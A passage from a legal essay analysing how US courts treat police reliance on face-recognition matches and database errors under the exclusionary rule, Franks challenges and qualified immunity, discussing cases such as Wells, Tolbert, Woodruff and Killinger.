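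In *Whiteley v. Warden, Wyoming State Penitentiary* (1971), the Supreme Court agreed that the Laramie officers were entitled to act on the bulletin but held that the trial court should have excluded the evidence. Having other officers make the arrest did not make it lawful, because the sheriff had not given the judge enough facts to show probable cause and the Laramie officers had learned nothing that linked the men to the burglary. They had confirmed only that the sheriff or his informant knew what the suspects looked like and what car they drove.

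The police won on the same principle in *United States v. Hensley* (1985). An informant gave police in St. Bernard, Ohio, a written statement that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in an armed robbery. The police there sent nearby departments a flyer asking them to hold him, but did not explain why they suspected him. Six days later, police in Covington, Kentucky, stopped him because of the flyer and found guns in his car. The justices unanimously allowed the evidence. The Covington officers did not need to know about the informant, because the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion and the stop was not significantly more intrusive than one that department could have made itself.

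Under this rule, a court reviewing a face match would have to trace the result back to whoever ran the search and ask what that person knew. When an intelligence centre tells a detective it has identified a suspect, the identification is only as good as the centre's evidence, which in the Cleveland case was a search that had returned at least eight photos. In Fargo, the detective could not get probable cause from West Fargo's police, who say they never had enough evidence to charge anyone. I know of no better test for an output that passes through several offices, because repeating a result confidently or to more people adds no evidence.

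The bulletin cases give less guidance on whether a court should exclude the evidence. When *Whiteley* was decided in 1971, courts excluded evidence almost automatically after finding a violation, and Rehnquist later wrote in *Evans* that *Whiteley* was a doubtful authority on exclusion. Since *Herring*, prosecutors can oppose exclusion by arguing that the officer was careful and the colleague's mistake was isolated.

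### A police database

When the minivan case went back to the trial court, witnesses explained why the records were missing. In 2010 Colorado's revenue department kept the data on temporary tags, and the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, which ran the police database, did not receive it. Every check of a Colorado temporary tag, genuine or forged, therefore came back "not on file", and nothing warned the user that the database held no such tags. The trial judge ruled that the stop had violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the drugs anyway.

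Three other judges of the Tenth Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Esquivel-Rios* (2015). They assumed that the stop was unconstitutional and asked whether the officer had been culpable or an agency negligent. Nobody had trained Dean on what the Colorado database contained, and he mistakenly remembered getting such records from it before. He had heard the dispatcher's warning before he stopped the van, but the judges called it equivocal and anecdotal, because the dispatcher said "usually," not "never," and did not know the cause.

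They also rejected the claim of systemic negligence. What goes into a database depends on budgets, staff and cooperation between agencies, and they did not think an incomplete database alone made an agency negligent. They read the Supreme Court's warnings about faulty records as warnings against police "boot-strapping", which seems to mean creating bad data and then making arrests based on it.

This standard is generous, since the court admitted the evidence even though checks of these tags were worthless until 2012. By the same reasoning, a department whose face search performs poorly on dim photos could attribute the weakness to limited resources, and an officer who had not been told about it would have acted reasonably. But the judges said the case might be different for a Colorado officer, because people in Colorado law enforcement knew of the gap. So a detective who borrows a neighbouring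 department's tool may have a better excuse than the department that runs it.

Esquivel-Rios needed an appeal and then a hearing with four witnesses to establish what a government database contained, and he had the burden of proving the violation. A defendant who wants to know how often a company's model makes mistakes is likely to have a harder time.

### An agency's own rule

In *United States v. Wells* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals, the highest local court in Washington, D.C., considered a case in which a law enforcement agency relied on its own authorization. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA) is a federal agency that supervises people released from prison in the city. In 2001 it authorized its officers to order "electronic monitoring" as a sanction, and from 2003 they used that power to impose GPS ankle monitors without asking a judge or the Parole Commission,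 which sets the conditions of release. CSOSA tracked tens of thousands of people, and city police could search the location data in real time.

Damairzio Wells began supervised release in January 2023. His supervision officer put him on a location monitor for a month after a positive marijuana test, and again in June because his urine samples were suspiciously hot. In July a woman reported that a tattooed man had robbed her at gunpoint. Police compared the time and places she gave with data from the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), and Wells came up as a "High Hit". They found him with some of her property, obtained warrants for his apartment and car, and found a gun and ammunition.

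That December, in a different case, the same court held that CSOSA had never had the legal power to impose GPS monitoring by itself, which made the searches unconstitutional. Prosecutors accepted that this covered Wells, but argued that his officer had followed the agency's regulation in good faith and that the agency had reasonably believed the regulation was lawful. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and on 28 August 2025 the appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

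Judge Joshua Deahl, writing for the majority, accepted that an officer cannot be expected to second-guess his own agency's rules, so he considered whether exclusion would deter the agency. In the Supreme Court's cases, he wrote, police had relied on roughly neutral outsiders who had no stake in prosecutions. CSOSA was a law enforcement agency that trained police to search its GPS data and advertised its help in fighting violent crime. If such an agency could escape exclusion by writing a regulation, it would have every reason to write aggressive ones. *Herring* did not help the government either, because CSOSA's mistake affected thousands of people and led directly to the evidence against Wells.

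The government's remaining argument was that CSOSA had read the law reasonably. Deahl answered with a hiker who reasonably believes she has an even chance of jumping a ten-foot gorge. Jumping is still reckless if there is a footbridge nearby, and CSOSA could have asked a judge or the Parole Commission to order the monitoring. In Deahl's view, nothing except suppressing the evidence was likely to deter the agency, because it is immune from damages suits and its officers have qualified immunity. After the December ruling, the D.C. Council simply passed a law to let the monitoring continue.

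Judge Roy McLeese dissented. He thought the Supreme Court had already settled that the test is whether the police conduct was objectively reasonable, and that lower courts may not also require approval by somebody neutral. The Court had applied the good-faith exception in *Herring*, where the clerk worked for a sheriff, and in *Krull*, where it said that legislators are not neutral in the way judges are. He thought most of the Court's reasons in *Krull* for trusting legislators also applied to CSOSA, whose regulation was public, unhurried and not aimed at any particular prosecution. He admitted there was a reasonable case for making agencies check their views with somebody else first, but he thought precedent ruled this out.

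McLeese also saw a tension in the majority's reasoning on deterrence. Deahl had written that the programme brought innumerable benefits to law enforcement and that he knew of only one other pending case the ruling would directly affect. McLeese replied that, if both were true, an agency determined to test the limits would repeat the conduct and accept the loss of a few cases. The majority's best answer is that without exclusion the agency would not lose even those cases.

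McLeese's reading better fits the broad language of *Herring* and *Davis*, but Deahl's better fits what the Supreme Court has decided. The Court has never excused police who relied only on their own judgement about the law, and the government's lawyer conceded that it was "unclear" whether it would go that far. Other courts are divided. Deahl cited federal appeals courts that read the good-faith exception narrowly, while McLeese cited other federal appeals courts, and the supreme courts of Wisconsin and Virginia, that read it more broadly.

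Neither the full D.C. court nor the Supreme Court appears to have taken up *Wells* since. A defence lawyer has used the ruling to try to exclude the evidence in a shooting case, according to the court-reporting site DC Witness. The ruling binds only the city's local courts, and its reasoning does not apply to searches that a judge approved. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington admitted evidence from a warrant to locate a drug suspect without needing to decide whether the warrant was legal, as Dreid (2026) reported in *With Warrants, Good Faith Worth More Than Legality*.

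### Applying *Wells* to a police department's AI tool

A department that buys a face-recognition system chooses the product, the gallery and often the match threshold, and it decides how much checking a match needs before an arrest. No neutral outsider approves these choices. If the department tells detectives that a match alone is enough for an arrest, a detective who obeys is in much the same position as Wells's supervision officer. Deahl's reasoning would hold the department accountable for that instruction, which would affect every search. The department also has an alternative, since its detectives can look for bank records or an alibi first.

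But CSOSA was wrong about its legal powers, and its monitor reported Wells's location correctly. A false match is a mistake of fact, which the Fourth Amendment allows if it is reasonable. If the tool tested well and the police had some other evidence, a court may find no violation. If it does find one, a single false match after proper checks looks more like the forgotten database entry in *Herring* than like two decades of unauthorised tracking. Police also gain less from false matches than CSOSA gained from unlawful monitoring, though a department may still benefit from a low match threshold that produces many leads, even if most are wrong.

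Warrants limit *Wells* further. Deahl wrote that exclusion would have been "off the table" if CSOSA had obtained a judge's approval. In a case like Fargo's, where a judge signed the arrest warrant, a defendant would therefore have to rely on *Leon* and show, for example, that the detective misled the judge. *Wells* matters more for warrantless searches and stops, such as stopping a car after a plate-reader alert or frisking someone near a reported gunshot.

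*Wells* seems a good guide to decisions that a department makes for all its cases, such as letting officers search people based on an alert alone, but it is a poor guide to one wrong output from a tool that the department had tested and told its officers to check.

### The vendor as a neutral outsider

Prosecutors could argue that the error came from the company that built the model. The company does not arrest anyone and has little stake in whether a particular defendant goes to prison, so under the reasoning of *Evans* it resembles a court clerk. On this view, excluding the evidence would punish the police for a programmer's mistake.

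Deahl's account of neutrality makes this harder to accept. He was impressed that CSOSA built and maintained its database partly to help police catch suspects, and a company that sells face recognition to police has the same purpose. It has no stake in any one prosecution, but its business depends on police finding the product useful. Exclusion could also influence the company through its customers, because a department that loses cases over a tool has a reason to demand better testing or switch to another tool. If the department set the threshold itself, it is also responsible for some of the errors.

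Some companies are further removed from police work. In *United States v. Miller*, police relied on an algorithm that Google uses to screen its users' email for child sexual abuse images. The lower court held that police could look at any image the algorithm had flagged. On appeal, EPIC argued that the government first had to prove that the screening method was reliable. Google has a better claim to neutrality than a company that sells to police, since it was checking its own service. But a court deciding whether police had enough suspicion would still need to know how often the algorithm is wrong, which Google's neutrality does not establish.

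## When does relying on a flawed AI output become unreasonable?

A judge who signs a warrant usually knows about an AI output only what the officer wrote about it. If the officer misdescribed the output, the officer can't rely on the judge's approval, because the judge never saw the real evidence. The first of *Leon*'s four situations covers this, and it comes from the Supreme Court's test in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978).

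### How the *Franks* test works

Courts presume that a warrant affidavit is truthful, so a defendant who disputes one must make a "substantial preliminary showing" to get a hearing. He must show that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the judge needed that statement to find probable cause. At the hearing, he must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the officer lied or was reckless. The court then removes the false statement. If the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause, the warrant stands even if the officer lied. Otherwise, the court voids the warrant and excludes whatever the police found.

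An omission can count as a false statement if the officer left out a fact to mislead the judge, or recklessly disregarded whether leaving it out would mislead. The court then asks whether including the fact would have defeated probable cause.

In *State v. Tolbert*, the first appeal in the Cleveland face-recognition case, Judge Deena Calabrese (2025) follows Ohio precedent in defining reckless disregard as having "serious doubts" about whether a statement is true. Negligence does not meet this test, because an officer who is merely careless has no such doubts. Officers often write affidavits quickly and from second-hand information, so many warrants would be invalid if any honest mistake could void one.

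Tolbert's lawyer, Brian Fallon, attached the whole Cleveland affidavit to *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected* (2024). The affidavit seems to contain a mistake of this kind. The detective swore that evidence might still be in the home because of interviews that took place after police sealed it on 13 November 2022. That date was 15 months before the murder he was investigating, so he had probably reused text from another case.

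A detective who believes a false match and describes it accurately in an affidavit has not lied. *Franks* can help a defendant when the detective knew something about the match that he left out.

### What the Cleveland detective left out

On the evening of 14 February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting Blake Story, who walked home and died there. The pictures were too poor to identify the gunman, but they showed him stepping into a driveway near 403 East 152nd Street before the shooting and later running towards that address. Detectives watched live video of the area, and on 20 February they saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk as the gunman go from there to a shop.

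They sent stills from the shop's cameras to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence centre that serves many police agencies. An analyst there ran a Clearview search, which returned eight photos, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The centre described Tolbert as a "likely match" in an email. Detectives then learned that he was on parole and living in Apartment 1 at 403.

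Detective Michael Legg applied for a warrant to search that apartment the same day. In paragraph 20 of his affidavit, he swore that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the centre, and he gave the parole address. He did not mention Clearview, its warning to verify results, its ban on using them as evidence in "any court filing", or the other photos. A judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit. A grand jury indicted Tolbert for aggravated murder. Prosecutors say they can't convict him without the evidence from the search, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

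In January 2025 the trial judge excluded that evidence. He compared the centre's result to a tip from an anonymous informant, and said it would have raised "a red flag" if the issuing judge had learned that the source itself called the information unreliable. But he did not decide whether Legg had lied or been reckless, or whether the affidavit would have been sufficient without the disputed paragraph. *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (Law360, 2025) reports that an Ohio appeals court declined in February to make him explain his ruling. On 25 September Calabrese and two colleagues reversed the ruling because the trial judge had not made those findings, and sent the case back. They did not decide whether an officer may call a face match an identification.

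The trial judge ruled for Tolbert again on 6 January 2026. This time he found it more likely than not that the affidavit contained statements that were "deliberately false or showed reckless disregard for the truth", and that the rest did not show probable cause. The State appealed three days later, and supporters of both sides had filed briefs by the end of April. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

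### The arguments in the second appeal

The defence objects mainly to the word "identification." The ACLU's brief compares its use to *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case in which an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect's photo. The witness had said only that the man in the photo looked "an awful lot like" the person he saw throw a punch, and a federal court held the officer's version misleading. A face search can rarely justify a stronger statement than that witness made.

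Tolbert also relies on an Ohio rule under which evidence can be excluded even if the officer did not lie. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), a suspect had said in a recording that he looked up his victim's address in court records. A detective inferred that he had done this online, using his computer rather than his phone, and obtained a warrant for the computer without telling the judge that this was an inference. Ohio's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. An officer may draw reasonable inferences, but the judge must be able to test the significant ones. Significance depends on how directly the inference bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it is.

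Legg's inference does badly on both counts, because it connected a named man to a particular apartment and depended on the software, the photo and the analyst's visual judgment. As the ACLU reads *Castagnola*, an Ohio officer who hid such an inference deliberately or with conscious indifference loses the warrant, whatever other evidence the affidavit contains. If he was only negligent, the court replaces the inference with the facts behind it, and he loses the warrant only if the corrected affidavit does not establish probable cause.

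Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that the State calls the match one part of a larger investigation and says detective work made the warrant valid regardless. The detectives had followed the gunman on video and identified the building before anyone ran a facial recognition search. They also compared the shop's pictures with other photos of Tolbert. According to the ACLU, the State argues that paragraph 20 made no difference to probable cause, because Legg also swore to seeing the suspect use the front door of 403, which leads only to Apartment 1. Clearview bars the use of its results in court filings, but the State says a warrant application is not a court filing. The trial judge held that it is, but the State has a point, since judges may approve searches based on hearsay that might not be admissible at trial.

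Tolbert's parole address probably helps the State most. Clearview's gallery covers people all over the world, so the search is very unlikely to have wrongly picked out someone who lived in the building the detectives were already watching. The man in the shop was therefore almost certainly Tolbert. But the match cannot show that the man in the shop was the gunman. The issuing judge's evidence for that was the building and a resemblance between two videos.

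Much now depends on how the appeals court corrects paragraph 20. If it strikes out the whole paragraph, the affidavit loses Tolbert's name and parole address, and connects only an unnamed man to a three-storey building with several apartments. The private entrance would connect him to a particular apartment, but Legg didn't mention it in his affidavit. If the court instead rewrites the paragraph to disclose the search, the eight photos and the warning, the address can stay and the State has a respectable argument for probable cause. The defence says that even the rewritten affidavit would not establish probable cause.

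The appeals court must accept the trial judge's findings of fact if credible evidence supports them. Legg admitted at the hearing that he had received several images and the disclaimer, so the finding of recklessness may survive. He could answer that he had no serious doubts because the parole address seemed to settle the matter. The State has more room to argue probable cause, because the appeals court decides for itself whether the facts meet the legal standard.

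### What puts an officer on notice

Under *Franks*, a warning can be evidence that the officer doubted what he swore. Under *Leon*, it also helps show whether a well-trained officer would have had doubts, even if this one did not.

Vendor warnings are easy to prove but not very informative. Clearview prints the same disclaimer on good matches and bad ones, and its contract with Cuyahoga County does not guarantee reliability, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. The company's website says federal tests found its algorithm highly accurate, though performance in real conditions can differ. A detective who reads all this has no special reason to distrust the match in front of him, but he cannot easily defend calling it an identification. If an analyst had telephoned Legg with only a name, Legg might have honestly sworn to the same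 words, and a court would have had to examine the analyst's conduct instead.

Department policies carry more weight because they are an officer's instructions from his own employer. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges, but has yet to prove, that the Florence police's policy treated matches only as leads and that the detective did not properly verify his identity.

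Breaking a department's rule does not by itself violate the Constitution. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) face-recognition policy tries to limit the consequences further, to internal discipline or criminal charges for a proven violation. A judge could probably still treat the policy as evidence of what the officer had learned. The ACLU cites a federal template that warned against treating a match as probable cause as early as 2017.

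An officer can see for himself how good a photo is. The still in the Cleveland case appears to show a small face turned away from the camera, though the court's copy is too poor to be sure. Blur, shadow and an awkward angle make errors more likely, but a detective without training may not know how much. How the police obtained the result also matters. The police chief of Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb where police ran 1,377 searches in 2025, told News 5 Cleveland that officers may submit several photos to get a usable result. One search there produced 284 leads. Each new attempt adds another chance of a false match, so a detective who reports only the attempt that worked leaves out something the judge would want to know.

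Evidence that points away from the suspect is the most serious kind of notice, because it concerns this match and not face recognition in general. Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, is suing over a search that wrongly matched him to a man who tried to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of Florida. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". Angela Lipps alleges that investigators in Fargo pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee, Agraz (2026) reports in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*. Much depends on when the police had that evidence. A detective who has an alibi in his file and leaves it out of the affidavit risks a finding of recklessness. If he never looked for one, a court may well call him negligent, and then *Franks*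 does not help the suspect.

An officer's knowledge of a tool's error record can also make reliance less reasonable. The ACLU quotes Detroit's former police chief as saying in 2020 that face recognition used on its own would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. That was a rough estimate, but a Detroit detective could hardly claim afterwards to believe that a match alone was reliable. An officer elsewhere might never have heard the remark.

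### A match that a jury could not hear

A Minnesota court examined the software itself in *State v. Archambault* (2024). During the unrest after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, somebody carried a large television out of a clinic in Saint Paul. An analyst at the sheriff's office in neighbouring Hennepin County ran a still from the security video through a program called FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photos. She ruled out several people by eye, decided that the man in the video was possibly Gerald Archambault, and passed on his name as a lead. She did not keep the search results.

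After a day-long hearing, Judge Andrew Gordon barred the match from trial. Minnesota requires new scientific evidence to be generally accepted and reliable, and he found that neither the program nor the process the analyst followed gave accurate results consistently. He wrote that the software was "designed to produce possibilities". But he refused to dismiss the charge for lack of probable cause, because police also had an independent tip naming Archambault.

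Gordon excluded the match because he thought it unreliable, not to deter the police, so the analyst's good faith made no difference. His order does not bind other courts, and it concerned one program used in one way. Prosecutors can also avoid a hearing on reliability. In *Tolbert* the State said it would not show the face match to a jury, so the court did not need to test the software under the rules for expert evidence. If police use a match only to get a warrant, the judge who reads the affidavit may be the only one who could question it before the search.

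Similar concerns arise with other machines. The Innocence Project, which joined the ACLU's brief, also warned of the risk of wrongful convictions in a brief filed in *Commonwealth v. Rios* (2025), a Massachusetts case about ShotSpotter gunshot detectors.

### Three affidavits about one match

Suppose a camera in a bank films a woman cashing a forged cheque. A face search returns eight photos, an analyst calls one of them a likely match, and a detective wants to search that woman's home. He could describe the match to the judge in three ways:

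- **Concealed.** Police received an identification of the suspect from an intelligence centre.
- **Disclosed.** Face-recognition software returned eight photos, an analyst thought one a likely match, and the vendor requires police to verify every result. Nobody has done so yet.
- **Confirmed.** The same disclosure, plus the fact that a bank guard had written down the number plate of the thief's car, which turned out to belong to the woman in the photo.

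A judge who reads the concealed version will probably sign it, because it seems to describe a finished identification. If the detective had read the warnings, the defence has a good argument that he was at least reckless. Once a court replaces the false word with the facts, it is left with the disclosed version, and a likely match from a list of eight is weak evidence for searching a home. The court should then exclude what police found, because *Leon*'s good-faith exception doesn't apply when the detective misled the judge.

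The disclosed version contains no falsehood, so *Franks* does not apply. A careful judge should refuse to sign it. If a judge signs anyway, the detective can argue that he told the whole truth and left the decision to the judge. The defence would answer that the affidavit was bare bones because its text shows that nobody had verified the lead. Courts have not settled this. Meredith's ruling helps the defence, but it concerned an arrest and a claim for damages. An honest detective with a weak affidavit might therefore keep the evidence the warrant produced, while one who hid the same weakness would lose it, which at least rewards candour.

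The confirmed version probably establishes probable cause. The number plate is useful because the guard noted it without knowing whom the software would pick. The detective would have added much less by only comparing the two faces himself. Concealing the tool might not invalidate the warrant, because under *Franks* a court that corrected the affidavit would still find probable cause. In Ohio, however, a deliberately hidden inference could invalidate the warrant anyway.

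Even the confirmed affidavit can lead police to the wrong person. If the thief was the woman's sister, who looks like her and had borrowed her car, both the match and the number plate would point to an innocent woman. The search would still be lawful, because probable cause requires only a fair probability.

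## Can a person arrested on a false AI match win damages?

A person arrested on a false AI match can win damages under § 1983 only by showing that the police lacked probable cause, even if the person was innocent. The officer can still claim qualified immunity, which usually fails only if an earlier court decision found similar conduct unlawful. Several people arrested after false face matches have won settlements, but no American jury appears to have awarded any of them damages.

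### An officer with a warrant

In 1981 Rhode Island police arrested James and Louisa Briggs at home before six in the morning, booked them and held them for several hours. A state trooper, Edward Malley, had interpreted a note about a wiretapped phone call to mean that the couple had shared marijuana at a party. A judge had signed the arrest warrants, but a grand jury did not indict, and the couple sued Malley.

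In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge's signature on a warrant does not by itself protect the officer who applied for it from damages. Justice White used the same test for damages that he had used for evidence in *Leon* two years earlier, which asks whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that his affidavit fell short of probable cause and that he should not have applied. If competent officers could disagree about that, the officer is immune. White accepted that a busy judge will sometimes sign a bad application, but he thought it fair to expect officers not to submit one. An affidavit based only on an unverified face match can therefore lead a court to exclude evidence against a guilty suspect, or make the officer liable for damages if the suspect was innocent.

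*Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012) has since given officers a further argument. A Los Angeles gang member had fired a sawed-off shotgun at his girlfriend's car. Detective Curt Messerschmidt applied for a warrant to search the home of the man's former foster mother, Augusta Millender, for all guns and anything connected with gangs. His sergeant, a lieutenant and a deputy district attorney reviewed the application before a judge approved it. Officers found Millender's own shotgun but not the gunman's.

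The Supreme Court held the officers immune even if the warrant was too broad. Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons a competent officer might have asked for it, and he counted the approval of superiors and a prosecutor in the officers' favor. He wrote that a ruling against the detective would mean the reviewers and the judge had also been plainly incompetent. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that under the majority's test "four wrongs apparently make a right". Justice Kagan objected that counting such approval lets members of the same team confer immunity on one another.

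Kagan's objection has more force when everyone is approving the same AI output. Suppose that a reviewer accepts half of all false face matches (an invented figure, though not far from the error rates that David White's team measured). If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, one false match in eight gets past them:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

But if all three compare the same two photos, a resemblance that fools the first will probably fool the others, and the share could stay close to half. A captain or prosecutor who reads only the affidavit may never see the photos. Each approval still makes the officer's reliance look more reasonable under *Messerschmidt*.

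The person arrested usually cannot sue the judge or the prosecutor instead. Judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts, and prosecutors have it for bringing charges. A prosecutor who advises police during an investigation has only qualified immunity, which is weaker. A court could limit the problem by asking what each reviewer knew. A prosecutor who approved a warrant without knowing that the "identification" came from a list of dozens of faces has given no opinion on whether such a match is good enough.

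### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

On 29 January 2023 Laurence Walker told Detroit police that he had spent part of the day with a woman he had just met, and that a man robbed him at gunpoint and took his car soon after he dropped her off. The next day a woman handed in Walker's phone at a petrol station. Officer LaShauntia Oliver, the lead investigator, took a still of her from the station's security video. The image was low quality, and a hat covered the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

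*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened next. A police investigator ran a face search, which returned 73 candidates. He narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff, and nothing in the record explains how. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. Walker now said the woman's name was Trinidad. A man police caught driving the stolen car gave the same name and said he was her Facebook friend, so police had another way to look for her.

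On 3 February a different detective put Woodruff's 2015 mug shot into a line-up of six photos, and Walker picked it. Oliver wrote a request for an arrest warrant the next day. A captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver saw immediately that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video and told a superior, who advised her to keep the questioning short and ask about an alibi. After failing to reach the prosecutor, Oliver told the arraignment magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff was having contractions by then, and she went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges lasted until 7 March.

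### Why her claims failed

Woodruff sued the city as well as Oliver, but in November 2024 the parties agreed to drop the city from the case. On 5 August 2025 Levy ruled for Oliver on every remaining claim.

Oliver first argued that she had not carried out the arrest herself, but Levy held that leading the investigation and writing the affidavit were enough to make her potentially liable. An arrest on a warrant that looks valid is normally lawful unless, as in *Franks*, the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge about something that mattered. Woodruff argued that the affidavit had left out the age of her photo, the tattoo on her arm and her pregnancy. Levy found no sign that Oliver had known about the photo's age or the pregnancy. Oliver did have a criminal history report that mentioned a tattoo, and she had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought that leaving this out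 might have been negligent but was not reckless, because the report did not give the tattoo's size or exact position, so it might not have shown in the video.

Woodruff also argued that a short drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy answered that a court judges a warrant by "the four corners of the affidavit", meaning what the officer wrote in it, rather than by what she might have discovered. Woodruff quoted *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), in which another appeals court denied immunity to an officer who ignored plain evidence of innocence. Levy found that case different because Woodruff did not claim that Oliver had known of any such evidence.

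Most of the other claims failed along with the first. The malicious prosecution claim required proof that Oliver had knowingly supplied false information or actively helped the prosecution, but she had tried to stop it after the arrest. The emotional distress claim failed because Michigan law protects officers who had probable cause. Levy added that keeping Woodruff's phone for a day was not sensible but was not outrageous.

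One weakness in the warrant was apparent from the affidavit, in which Oliver wrote that Walker believed the woman had drugged him and that his behaviour on video fitted this. Woodruff's lawyer argued that Walker had not been drugged. Accepting that he had been might have served her better, because an identification is much weaker if the witness was drugged when he saw the suspect.

### The argument Woodruff did not make

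The ACLU had given Levy a different reason to doubt the line-up. A line-up is useful when police suspect someone for another reason and want to know whether a witness recognises her. Here software had searched for faces resembling the woman in the video, and a detective had placed the photo it returned beside photos of five people chosen by hand, who were likely to look less like her. A witness looking for the closest resemblance would therefore tend to pick the software's match more often than the one time in six expected from a random guess. On this view Walker's choice did not confirm the match, because both depended on the same likeness. Oliver's side accepted that a face match alone is not enough for an arrest, so without the line-up there would have been little left to support probable cause.

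At a hearing in April 2025, Woodruff declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that the line-up had been tainted. Courts ordinarily decide only the points that the parties raise, so Judge Levy left the question open. She still discussed the technology for several pages and called the ACLU's points compelling.

Levy added in a footnote that winning this point would probably not have changed the outcome. Even if the use of face recognition meant that the warrant lacked probable cause, Oliver would "likely be entitled to qualified immunity", since nobody had cited an earlier case with similar facts. Every officer knows that an arrest requires probable cause, but in *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987) the Supreme Court held that a right stated so generally is not enough to defeat immunity.

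Since 2009 federal judges have been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution. A judge who does so sets no precedent for the next victim, which can keep the law from ever becoming clear. The ACLU had asked Judge Levy to decide the constitutional question first for that reason. It quoted an appeals court's warning, from a case about good faith and evidence, that courts that always skip new questions would give the government "carte blanche".

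Levy's footnote does leave later plaintiffs an opening. In the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Michigan, Ohio and Kentucky, judges may consider decisions by the region's trial courts when deciding whether a right was clearly established. Judge Meredith's November 2026 ruling for Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky could therefore help people arrested in the region later, though it came too late to warn the detective who arrested Osorio.

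Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, told reporters he would appeal, and the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* described an appeal as under way. No appeals ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. A supporting brief in the Cleveland case, NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026), cites Levy's decision without listing any later history in the case, which is weak evidence that no appeals ruling had come by April.

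### When the officer could have checked

Plaintiffs do better when the officer could see evidence of the mistake. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a wanted GMC truck. The reader's photo was too dark to confirm the number. Another officer, Sergeant Ja Han Kim, heard about the match on the radio, saw the Lexus and pulled up behind it at a red light without reading the whole plate. Officers then ordered Green out at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

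In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived Denise Green's suit over a stop based on a misread license plate. The police knew that the plate reader made mistakes, and a jury could find that Sergeant Kim should have read the plate himself before treating her as a car thief. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Qualified Immunity* guidance for trial judges, a case should go to trial if jurors could find a violation and the right was clearly established.

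Courts have refused officers immunity for identification errors that involved no software. Jennifer Heath Box spent three days in a Florida jail in December 2022 because deputies had mistaken her for another woman. In September 2025 a federal judge let her suit go forward, according to the Institute for Justice's press release *Broward County Officers Not Entitled to Qualified Immunity* (2025), which describes officers overlooking obvious evidence that they had the wrong person.

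A face match is harder to check than a number plate match. In September 2023, face-recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, reported that Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, was a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. Killinger offered several documents to prove his identity. Officer Richard Jager thought the two men looked strikingly alike, suspected that Killinger had a second set of identity papers, and arrested him for trespassing. A fingerprint check at the jail showed that he was not the banned man.

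Green's case is binding law in Nevada, but an officer can settle whether a plate matches by reading it. Looking at a face can't settle whether the software found the right person, because the software chose that face for its resemblance. Jager compared the photos and thought they confirmed the match. The documents were the better check, but he discounted them because the software had already given him reason to think they were false. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du held Jager immune for the arrest itself, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, but Killinger is still suing him for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence.

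Those last claims concern what Jager did after the match. His report stated that Killinger had shown casino staff conflicting identification, and Killinger's lawyer says Jager has since admitted this was untrue. An officer who honestly believed a bad match may get immunity for the arrest, but that belief does not excuse inventing facts to justify the arrest.

### Suing the city

Du also allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant. *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) governs such claims. In that case, women who worked for New York City challenged a policy that forced them to take unpaid maternity leave before they medically needed it. The Supreme Court ruled that people can sue cities under § 1983, but only over a city's own policy or custom.

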